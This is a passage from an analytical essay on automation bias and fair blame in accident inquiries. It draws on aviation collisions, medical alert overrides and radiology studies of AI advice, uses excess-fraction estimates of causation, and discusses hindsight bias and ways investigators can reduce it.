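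Other crews had also responded badly to TCAS commands. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL was preparing when the collision happened, describes seven events. Crews responded inadequately in five, including one in which a controller had given an avoiding instruction opposite to the TCAS command. EUROCONTROL chose these events to make a point, so they cannot show how often crews responded badly, but they do show that conflict between controllers' instructions and TCAS commands was a known hazard.

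On this evidence the crew under-relied on TCAS, because their own manual forbade descending against a command to climb. The evidence that they were personally careless is much weaker, because the BFU could not determine why the captain chose to descend. It offered three possible reasons: he had high expectations of controllers, he doubted that TCAS entitled him to depart from an instruction, or he didn't know that the other aircraft would normally receive a complementary command. A captain who knew about the complementary command and descended anyway would deserve far more criticism than one whose instructors had never made it clear.

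The BFU named the crew's manoeuvre against the TCAS command as an immediate cause and the incomplete, partly contradictory rules as a systemic one. In October 2002 it recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS commands whatever a controller says. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on a pilot's training website, reports that ICAO now agrees. A crew that flew against a TCAS command today would therefore have much less of an excuse.

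### The evidence an inquiry needs

The operator's recent history with the same type of alert matters more than the system's overall record. Investigators should find out how many such alerts the operator had received in the preceding weeks, how many were correct, and whether anyone told the operator which ones. They should also check whether the operator responded differently to minor and severe alerts. Someone who closed minor alerts in two seconds but read severe ones was still exercising judgement, while someone who closed both equally fast had probably stopped reading.

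Investigators also need proof that the alert reached the operator. At 21:35:00 on the night of the collision, the Zurich computer sounded a conflict warning at the controller's workstation, and nobody in the control room noticed it. Maintenance work had made the visual warning unavailable, which the controller did not realise. It would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A log entry that an alert was issued is therefore very weak evidence that anyone noticed it, and the copilot's voice on the cockpit recording is much stronger evidence of perception. The BFU recommended that ICAO require recordings of background sound at controllers' workstations, as in cockpits. In a hospital, a warning that stays open until someone clicks on it is better evidence than a sound, but the click shows only that someone closed it.

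Any reason a doctor entered when overriding the alert is useful because the doctor wrote it before knowing how the case would end. Common entries in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed include "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before", and investigators can check both against the chart. If the doctor promised to monitor the patient's kidneys but ordered no blood test, the entry was probably the quickest way to dismiss the alert. Some doctors chose "other" and typed nothing, which leaves investigators with only the override.

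Finally, investigators should compare the operator with colleagues who received the same alert in similar cases. Hospital logs can be large enough for this. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* used data on 611 physicians in a single emergency department. The comparison depends on how overrides are counted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* also counts an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, because its researchers' earlier method counted only unchanged orders and missed the many doctors who cancelled an order and later entered it again. Without that correction, a colleague who seems to have heeded the warning may have done the same thing as the operator.

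If most colleagues heeded the alert, the operator needs to explain why they ignored it. If nearly all of them overrode it, the operator's decision was typical, though it may still have been wrong, as most of the kidney overrides were. The inquiry should then ask why the hospital kept showing doctors an alert it could see they were dismissing.

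## Did the advice change the decision?

An operator who follows wrong advice might have made the same error with no advice. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, for example, medical students often missed the unsafe medicine when they had no software.

To find out whether advice changed a decision, investigators have to consider what the same operator would have decided with the same case and workload but without the advice. If the decision would have been different, the advice caused the error. Whether it was reasonable to rely on the advice is a separate question.

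### Evidence about the operator

The best evidence is a judgement that the operator recorded before seeing the advice, which researchers obtain by asking for each decision before and after the advice. If the first judgement was wrong, the advice did not introduce the mistake. The advice could still have kept the operator from correcting the mistake, because people have less reason to recheck a view that has just been confirmed.

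AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a proposal in which radiologists would write down their impression of a scan before seeing the AI result. The system would have to lock that entry so that nobody could revise it later. Radiologists who know that an AI result will follow may take less care over the first reading, which would make them look worse without AI than they really are.

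Where no such entry exists, investigators can look for signs that the operator changed course after the advice arrived. An audit log might show that a doctor started to order a scan and cancelled it seconds after the software reported nothing wrong. But people also change their minds without advice, as happened in the breast-lesion study that Elnaeem describes. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a Milan experiment in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in around a third of cases. Some of them might have changed their decision on any second look, so the useful figure is how much more often people change their decisions with advice than without it.

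An operator's results on similar cases without advice are weaker evidence. These cases may come from before the employer installed the software or from days when it was out of service, and there are usually few of them. An operator who made four errors in 20 unaided cases has an observed error rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 44%.

It also matters when the operator did the unaided work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, 28.4% of the time before AI came into routine use at their centres and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so something other than AI may explain the drop. If skills do fade, an operator's results from before the tool arrived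 suggest what would have happened if the employer had never bought it, while recent unaided results suggest what would have happened if it had been switched off that day.

Group experiments are the weakest evidence about one operator because they measure other people on other cases, but they are often all that an inquiry has. A well-designed experiment also provides error rates with and without wrong advice on the same cases, which an individual's file rarely contains.

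### Calculating the excess fraction

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists saw a suggested rating beside each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestion was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

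| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists therefore made errors on 54.5% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Suppose that they would have made errors on 20% of the same mammograms with no suggestion. In 1,000 readings, that means 545 errors with the wrong suggestion and 200 without it. If all 200 are among the 545, the other 345 errors happened only because of the suggestion, and 345 is about 63% of 545. As a formula:

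excess fraction = (error rate with wrong advice − unaided error rate) ÷ error rate with wrong advice

= (54.5 − 20) ÷ 54.5 ≈ 0.63

The fraction exceeds one half, the threshold for proof in a civil court, when wrong advice more than doubles the error rate. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), an American appeals court applied a similar doubling test to evidence that a drug had caused birth defects.

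The 20% unaided error rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A rate of 10% gives an excess fraction of 82%, and a rate of 40% gives 27%. The experiment cannot show which rate is closest to the true one, because Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they acknowledged this limitation.

The error rate with right suggestions, 17.7% for the most experienced group, is not a substitute for the unaided error rate. Using it would give an excess fraction of 68%, but right suggestions may have prevented some errors. If they did, the unaided error rate was above 17.7% and the true excess fraction was below 68%. Each radiologist also saw the right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, which may not have been equally difficult.

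The comparison with correct suggestions is better for judging whether a properly working tool would have prevented the error. That may matter in a claim against the manufacturer, since the hospital bought the tool expecting it to work. To judge whether relying on the tool caused the radiologist's error, investigators need to know how the radiologist would have done without it.

### When the fraction is a probability of causation

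Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), define the probability of necessity. In this setting, it is the probability that an error made with wrong advice would not have happened without that advice. They prove that the excess fraction equals this probability under exogeneity and monotonicity, and add that writers on attribution rarely state these assumptions.

Exogeneity here means that decisions made with and without the advice are otherwise comparable. Ordinary workplace records often don't meet this condition, because software and people tend to find the same cases hard. For example, shipping papers that describe batteries as phone cases will mislead both the software and the reviewer. Reviewers' unaided error rate on average pallets is therefore too low an estimate for the pallets that the software gets wrong, so using it makes the excess fraction too high.

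Monotonicity means that wrong advice never prevents an error. It can fail if a reader distrusts a suggestion, looks again and finds something they would otherwise have missed. Suppose that wrong suggestions prevent errors in 50 of the 200 readings that would have gone wrong without advice. Only 150 of the 545 errors made with the advice would then have happened without it, so the advice caused the other 395, or about 72%. If the comparison is sound but monotonicity fails, the excess fraction is therefore the minimum share of errors that the advice caused.

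Some errors also depend partly on chance. A radiologist who would miss a faint tumour half the time has no fixed unaided result to compare with the actual one. For such outcomes, *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) replaces monotonicity with the weaker assumption that the cause never lowers anyone's chance of the outcome, and derives upper and lower limits for the probabilities of causation. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) does similar work for graded outcomes such as BI-RADS ratings, where the question is how likely a reader who gave one rating would have been to give another without the advice. An expert who gives a court a single exact percentage is probably claiming too much.

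### Experiments that measured unaided errors

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a September 2026 trial in which 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the physicians saw its suggestions only in randomly chosen consultations. For cases where the AI was wrong, the researchers could therefore get a baseline by counting how often physicians reached the same wrong answer without seeing it.

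When the AI's wrong suggestion was on the screen, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the suggestion was hidden, the diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The difference is about 29% of the higher rate (the excess fraction), so on these figures most physicians who gave the AI's wrong diagnosis would have given it anyway. The physicians and the AI were working from the same conversation, which seems to have misled both.

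The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), so the trial is compatible with either no effect or a large one. The comparison is also imperfect because the displayed suggestions could influence what physicians asked next, and so which consultations ended with a wrong AI suggestion. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. Even so, the hidden suggestions make the trial a better test of causation than a larger study that compares wrong advice only with right advice.

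In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. On 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly flagged, they did better with the tool, clearing 39% instead of 21%.

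The table shows the formula applied to these results and to those of Lyell and colleagues. The calculation for Taib and colleagues uses the medians as if they were rates for the whole group.

| Experiment and type of wrong advice | Error rate with wrong advice | Unaided error rate | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues: software misses an unsafe medicine | 77.8% | 49.1% | 37% |
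| Lyell and colleagues: false alarm about a safe medicine | 64.3% | 7.4% | 88% |
| Taib and colleagues: AI misses a cancer | 61% | 29% | 52% |
| Taib and colleagues: AI flags a healthy case | 61% | 79% | Negative |
| Cusacovich and colleagues: wrong suggested diagnosis | 56.9% | 40.4% | 29% |

The students in the prescribing experiment seldom withheld a safe medicine on their own, so when they withheld one after a false alarm, the alarm was very probably the cause. They often missed unsafe medicines unaided, so the software's silence explains a much smaller share of the ones they missed when using it. In other cases, an omission error is likely to be similarly hard to attribute to the software if the problem was hard to spot without help.

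The negative result means the readers made fewer errors with the wrong flags than without them, but the flags may still have caused some errors while preventing others. Unaided readers were right in only 21% of these cases, so the flags could have caused at most 21 of every 61 errors, about a third.

The improvement may have come from the suspicion score the tool also displayed, because a low score could have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with three flags that scored 35% or less. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it as suspicious without AI, and two did so with AI. However, everyone read without AI first. If readers had become less willing to call women back for further tests by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women even if the tool had no effect.

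Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. The difference is consistent with a less thorough search, but it is too small to recognise in a recording of one reading.

### Experiments with a weaker comparison

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, studied 21 clinicians and trainees who decided whether children needed an autism evaluation. Each participant reviewed four real cases, two of them with software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. Participants were right in 20 of 32 decisions (62.5%) when the software was right, and in 4 of 10 (40.0%) when it was wrong. Without the software, they were right in 28 of 42 decisions (66.7%).

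Putting the 60% and 33.3% error rates into the formula gives an excess fraction of 44%. But the unaided rate covers all eight cases in the study, and the software was wrong in only two. In one of those two, clinicians erred in four of six decisions with the software and three of six without it, which gives an excess fraction of 25%. Six decisions on each side are far too few to trust, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in that case stating that the child had autism. Still, the drop from 44% to 25% shows how much the result can change when both rates come from a case in which the software was wrong.

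The clinicians' confidence would not have helped an investigator either. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.40 when the software was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. An operator who was misled could therefore remember feeling as sure as one who was not.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with optional diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. The researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases for half the physicians, and the other half received advice without those errors. The group given the errors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

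This is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained physicians, but it can't be used to calculate an excess fraction because the comparison group received correct advice, as in the mammography experiment of Dratsch and colleagues. The percentages are also scores rather than rates of correct decisions. For example, the trial's score for the physician's top choice gave 18 points for the best diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable alternative, according to a copy of its registration on MedPath. A physician who chose the alternative every time would score 50% without giving an incorrect answer.

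None of these experiments shows that people trust machines more than they would trust a colleague. Sánchez describes a study in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI system. An inquiry can therefore find that advice caused an error without finding that the operator trusted it more because it came from a machine.

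### From the group to one person

An excess fraction of 63% means that, of 100 similar errors, about 63 would not have happened without the advice, but it does not identify which ones. That hardly matters to an employer deciding whether to replace the software. In a case against one operator, 63% is a reasonable probability that the error would not have happened without the advice only if nothing else relevant is known about the operator or the case. By the time an inquiry has finished collecting evidence, more is usually known.

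The operator's experience can change the figure considerably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes flagged an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. The results below cover those false alarms, with 30 readings per group in each condition. The last column counts any rating other than "unremarkable" as an error.

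| Readers | Rated unremarkable without AI | Rated unremarkable with false AI finding | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 52% |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 25% |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 0% |
| All | 56 of 90 | 40 of 90 | 32% |

The overall figure of 32% does not fit any of the three groups well. It would understate the AI's effect on a trainee, and it might lead an inquiry to excuse a senior reader who would have made the error anyway. The autism study suggests a similar difference between groups. With wrong advice, trainees were wrong in all four of their decisions and fully trained clinicians in two of six, but these numbers are tiny.

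The effect of AI advice depends on the case as well as the person. In the simulated consultations, displaying the AI's suggestions raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis by 43.9 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, partly because they measured difficulty from the same physicians' unaided performance. Still, the average effect across all cases could be a badly wrong estimate of the effect in an easy case.

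Experts can choose a comparison group that resembles the operator more closely, but each restriction leaves fewer people to compare and gives both sides in a lawsuit more room to pick the group that suits them. An expert should have to justify the choice of group on grounds other than the result it produces.

The employer's records may allow a better comparison than any published experiment. Suppose the freight company's software was out of service for a month. Investigators could run the same version over that month's records, pick out the dangerous pallets it would have labelled "ordinary", and count how many the reviewer approved unaided. This resembles the use of hidden suggestions in the experiment by Cusacovich and colleagues, but with the reviewer as the only subject. The comparison would be less reliable if the reviewer took more care that month because the software was unavailable.

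Direct evidence about the decision can outweigh all the group figures. If the reviewer approved the pallet before the label had loaded, the label did not affect the approval, even if labels do sway reviewers on average. A first entry of "dangerous" would be nearly conclusive evidence that the label did affect it. A group figure of 63% alone might support a finding that the advice probably caused the error, but it leaves a 37% chance that it did not, which is far too much doubt for any criminal charge that depends on this point.

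### How laboratory conditions differ from work

Researchers need many wrong suggestions to measure their effect, so wrong advice is much more common in experiments than it usually is at work. The advice was wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, almost half of the cases in Taib and colleagues' experiment, and half of the misled group's cases in the Pakistani trial. Sánchez notes that the 30% rate is far higher than the error rate of systems in clinical use.

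This difference could bias the results either way. Participants who keep seeing bad advice may grow suspicious and follow the advice less than they would after months of good advice at work. But they know that no patient will suffer, so they may accept a suggestion that they would check on a real ward. Low stakes can also raise the unaided error rate, so we can't tell from the laboratory figure alone whether the excess fraction would be higher or lower at work.

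Cancers are also much more common in test sets than in ordinary screening. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used one cancer for every healthy case to study how such a high proportion affects readers. The Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe, in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), puts the proportion in North American screening at about 0.4% and notes that readers miss more cancers when cancers are rarer. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate how often a radiologist working unaided would miss a cancer in ordinary screening. If the miss rate with wrong advice were the same in both settings, these studies would overestimate the excess fraction.

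Evidence from real clinics is less alarming, but it doesn't show how people respond to a particular wrong suggestion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessments. An automatic classifier could not reliably tell their clinical notes from those of physicians who had received none, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. But the classifier tested for systematic differences across many notes and could have missed a few serious errors.

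A tool can also improve overall results and still cause an operator to miss an individual case. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. These results give a hospital a strong reason to use such a tool, but they don't settle a patient's claim that the radiologist would have seen her tumour if the software had not missed it.

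## How can investigators avoid judging the operator by the outcome?

People who judge whether an operator checked enough usually already know that someone was hurt. Experiments show that this knowledge makes the harm look more foreseeable and the decision look worse, even to experienced professionals who are trying to be fair.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 article. He had students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war in 1814 between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. He told some students that one of the four outcomes had happened and told the others no outcome. Students who were told that the British had won put the probability of a British victory at 57.2% on average,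 compared with 33.8% among those told no outcome. Learning an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Some increase could be reasonable, because the result of a war is evidence of how strong the two sides were. So in another experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who didn't know it. He also asked students to guess the answers of others who hadn't been told the outcome, and knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. An investigator who tries to imagine what an operator expected has much the same task.

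Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, found an average standardised effect of 0.60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12. But the evidence for the bias extends well beyond Fischhoff's experiments. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 papers that discuss it, with examples from medical diagnosis, labour disputes and terrorist attacks. Investigators should expect the bias but not assume that its size is always the same.

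Knowing the outcome can also distort judgement even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. In a later experiment, a man gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of winning $300 on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although he could not have learned anything more before choosing.

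In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even the 44 participants who said outcomes should not count gave lower ratings after a failure.

The most relevant evidence for accident inquiries comes from expert reviewers. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by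 28 points. A shift that large could move most of a panel from approving an operator's conduct to condemning it.

The effect does not appear in every case. Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019), in *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians' assessment of care quality*, had clinicians score the care in three case notes. According to St Emlyn's *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, clinicians judged some identical care much more harshly when the patient died, but showed no bias in a case of chest pain. Senior clinicians did no better than junior ones. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, found the bias in novices but not in professionals who rated offenders' risk of reoffending. However, the study had only 49 professionals across three conditions, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

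Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision if the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. A bad outcome is therefore a good reason to open an inquiry. But once investigators have established what the operator saw and how often such advice was wrong, the outcome adds little evidence about the quality of the decision.

### Why automated advice looks clearer afterwards

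The outcome that Fischhoff's students were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. The account said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who heard that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at an average of 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who heard that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Automated advice can easily seem more important in hindsight because it is short, has a time stamp and turns out to be right or wrong. The operator then seems to have ignored a clear warning if the advice was right, or trusted a faulty machine if it was wrong. The file may not record the operator's other reasons for the decision, such as a colleague's remark or a run of false alarms that morning.

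Investigators also see an unrepresentative sample of the advice. In the earlier worked example of a warning for a rare condition, 84% of the warnings were false. An operator who ignores a false warning causes no harm, so nobody investigates. Every ignored warning that leads to an inquiry into a missed condition is therefore correct. Similarly, when investigators look into harm from bad advice, they see the one wrong label that a reviewer approved and not the 999 correct ones.

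Knowing the outcome can affect whether experts find a bias in the operator. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016) asked physicians with an interest in diagnostic error to identify cognitive biases in eight ambiguous cases. The physicians disagreed with one another, and they reported twice as many biases when the outcome implied that the diagnosis had been wrong. An expert who finds "automation bias" in a case that ended badly should have to show that the same method would not find it in a similar case that ended well.

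### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment on how people judge a radiologist whose findings differ from an AI system's. According to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed sells AI for radiology, so it has an interest in the subject. Some participants read that no AI had been involved, others that an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and others that the system had found it. Some of those who read about an AI system also learned its error rate. The table shows the results for the brain bleed, and its second row comes from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

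| What the mock jurors read about the AI | Share who held the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| It also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| It also missed the bleed, and its false omission rate was given | About one-third |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |
| It found the bleed, and half of its positive findings are false | 48.8% |

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had found the cancer, and 63.5% did when the AI had missed it.

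The radiologist made the same error in every version, but the AI's result is relevant to judging that error in a way that a patient's death is not. If the AI finds a bleed, that suggests the bleed was visible, and a radiologist who saw the flag had a reason to look again. The jurors may therefore have been right to be harsher, but they could still overestimate how strong that reason was if they didn't know how often the AI raised false alarms.

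Disclosing the AI's error rate made jurors more lenient, but not necessarily more accurate. If half of the AI's positive findings are false, a flagged scan still has an even chance of showing a real bleed, so the error rate is a poor defence for a radiologist who dismissed the flag without checking the scan.

A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found that a radiologist who had read it once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice and made the same error. The jurors were responding to a real difference in conduct. An inquiry would also need to know whether the second reading was a serious check or a formality.

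### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for failures of automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. She compared the operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, where a misleading indicator light led operators to believe that an open valve had closed, and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots lost control after the autopilot disconnected.

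The argument makes one claim about where blame goes and another that the blame is undeserved. The second claim depends on how much control the operator had. It poorly fits the officers of the Royal Majesty, who had about thirty hourly opportunities to compare the GPS with a working second receiver, and the UCSF nurse, who had a doubt, a colleague to ask and time to ask her.

Investigators and courts don't always blame only the operator closest to the accident. The NTSB named the design of the Royal Majesty's equipment and the company's training among the causes of the grounding. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company of negligent homicide. These are a few well-known cases, so they can't show how often operators take blame that belongs to others.

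Elish's argument is most useful as a reason to establish what control the operator had before assigning blame. Investigators should ask whether the operator had a cue, enough time to act on it and a means of doing so. If any of these was missing, criticism should probably be directed elsewhere. Even if the operator had all three, the employer may still be at fault for the conditions that made a lapse likely.

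### Rebuilding the situation before judging it

To reduce the influence of the outcome, investigators can start from the last uneventful moment and work forward. For each minute, they list only the information that had reached the operator, what else needed attention, and what similar cues had usually meant before. They then write down what the operator could reasonably have concluded before adding the next minute. For the Royal Majesty's second officer at 21:45, they would record that the buoy was missing, perhaps because the radar had failed to pick it up, without treating its absence as a sign of the grounding 40 minutes later.

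The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand advises that phrases such as "the pilot should have" in a report are a sign of hindsight bias. The warning is useful, but investigators who never said what someone should have done could not find anyone at fault. The phrase is fair when it refers to a standard that applied before the accident, such as a written rule or a check that was clearly worth the effort, but not when the only support for it is that the check would have prevented this particular accident.

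Fischhoff's results show that telling people to forget the outcome is not enough. A detailed timeline gives investigators more information, and some experimental evidence supports focusing on the operator's reasoning. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues (2016) in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias. That work did not test a full accident timeline, and the people who compile one still know the outcome.

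### The substitution test with real operators

In the substitution test, investigators ask whether comparable operators in the same situation, with the same information, would have acted the same way. The New Zealand authority asks whether another pilot with the same skill and experience *could* have made the error and, if so, treats it as a problem with the system. That version is too easy to pass, because somebody else could make almost any error. Investigators need to estimate what proportion of comparable people would have done the same.

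Investigators often judge an operator by imagining a colleague in the same position, but knowing the outcome distorts this judgment too. In the heart-operation case, Aiyer and colleagues asked whether most people would have gone ahead with the operation. Agreement averaged 4.04 on a five-point scale after a success and 3.78 after a failure. The difference is small and comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, but it is consistent with Fischhoff's finding about guesses of what other people thought.

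A better test uses real operators who don't know what happened. In the freight example, investigators could put a copy of the pallet's record into the ordinary queue of 20 reviewers at another depot, with a safeguard to stop anything from being loaded. If 14 of them approve it, the original reviewer acted much as others do. The approval rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. If only one approves it, the original reviewer's approval needs explaining, though investigators should first check whether the comparison group had the same workload and experience with the software.

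There is some evidence that practitioners are less influenced by the outcome when asked what they would do than when asked to grade a colleague. Researchers sent summaries of malpractice cases to 350 primary care physicians, and 63% responded. In three closed cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of respondents said they would have made a different referral decision from the defendant. Changing the patient's symptoms affected their answers, but changing the outcome hardly did. However, the summaries quoted experts from both sides, so the physicians knew the referral was in dispute, unlike a busy doctor in a clinic. Their answers may therefore overstate how many would have acted differently.

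Passing the test clears the individual but does not show that the practice is sound. If 14 of 20 reviewers approve damaged batteries as ordinary goods, dismissing one will not make the warehouse safer. Courts have long recognised that a common practice can be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Learned Hand's court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few other owners supplied them.

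### Reviewers who don't know the ending

Investigators can also ask outside experts to judge the decision without telling them how it ended:

1. Someone prepares a file that stops at the moment of decision and includes everything the operator could see.
2. The inquiry adds similar files in which nobody was hurt, chosen by a fixed rule such as every fiftieth approval that month.
3. Reviewers rate the checking in each file against a written standard.
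4. The inquiry compares the ratings, and only then tells the reviewers which case ended in harm.

The harmless files matter because a reviewer who receives only one file will guess that something went wrong. They also provide a baseline. If reviewers criticise the fatal approval and six in ten of the harmless ones, checking was poor across the company and the operator's conduct was ordinary there.

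Caplan and colleagues found that changing only the severity of an injury changed the ratings substantially, which is a strong reason to hide severity from reviewers. Their experiment doesn't prove that blinded reviewers reach correct conclusions, because it had no independent measure of whether the care was appropriate. It also didn't test the use of harmless cases, because all 21 cases involved an injury.

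Blinding reviewers to the outcome is hard when the accident is famous. Any airline pilot would recognise Asiana 214 from the approach data. The person who prepares the file may also know the outcome and choose facts that now look important, so it is safer to include everything on a list drawn up beforehand. Engineers looking for the cause of a fire have to know there was one, but the inquiry can give the question of the operator's conduct to other people.

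### Rival explanations in writing

Before deciding why the operator acted, investigators should write down the plausible explanations and the evidence they would expect if each were true. In the eleven-second approval, a reviewer who trusted the software would probably have approved similar records just as quickly on quiet days, while a rushed reviewer would have slowed down when the queue was short. If the shipper's papers were false throughout, colleagues would have approved the pallet too. Investigators can then look for evidence that distinguishes these explanations, rather than more support for the one they thought of first.

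This safeguard has direct experimental support, although not from accident inquiries. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave a case history to 194 neuropsychologists, some of whom also learned the supposedly correct diagnosis. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to give one reason why each possible diagnosis might be right. But Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that asking people for many ways an event could have turned out differently increased the bias, apparently because people who struggled to think of alternatives concluded that the actual outcome had been likely all along. Three or four explanations that investigators can test are probably more useful than an exhaustive list.

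## What have military inquiries found about reliance on automated systems?

The public seldom sees the military records needed to test rival explanations of an operator's conduct. Official reports exist on the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 and the British Tornado jet that an American Patriot missile battery shot down in 2003. Most of the evidence on the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

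### USS Vincennes

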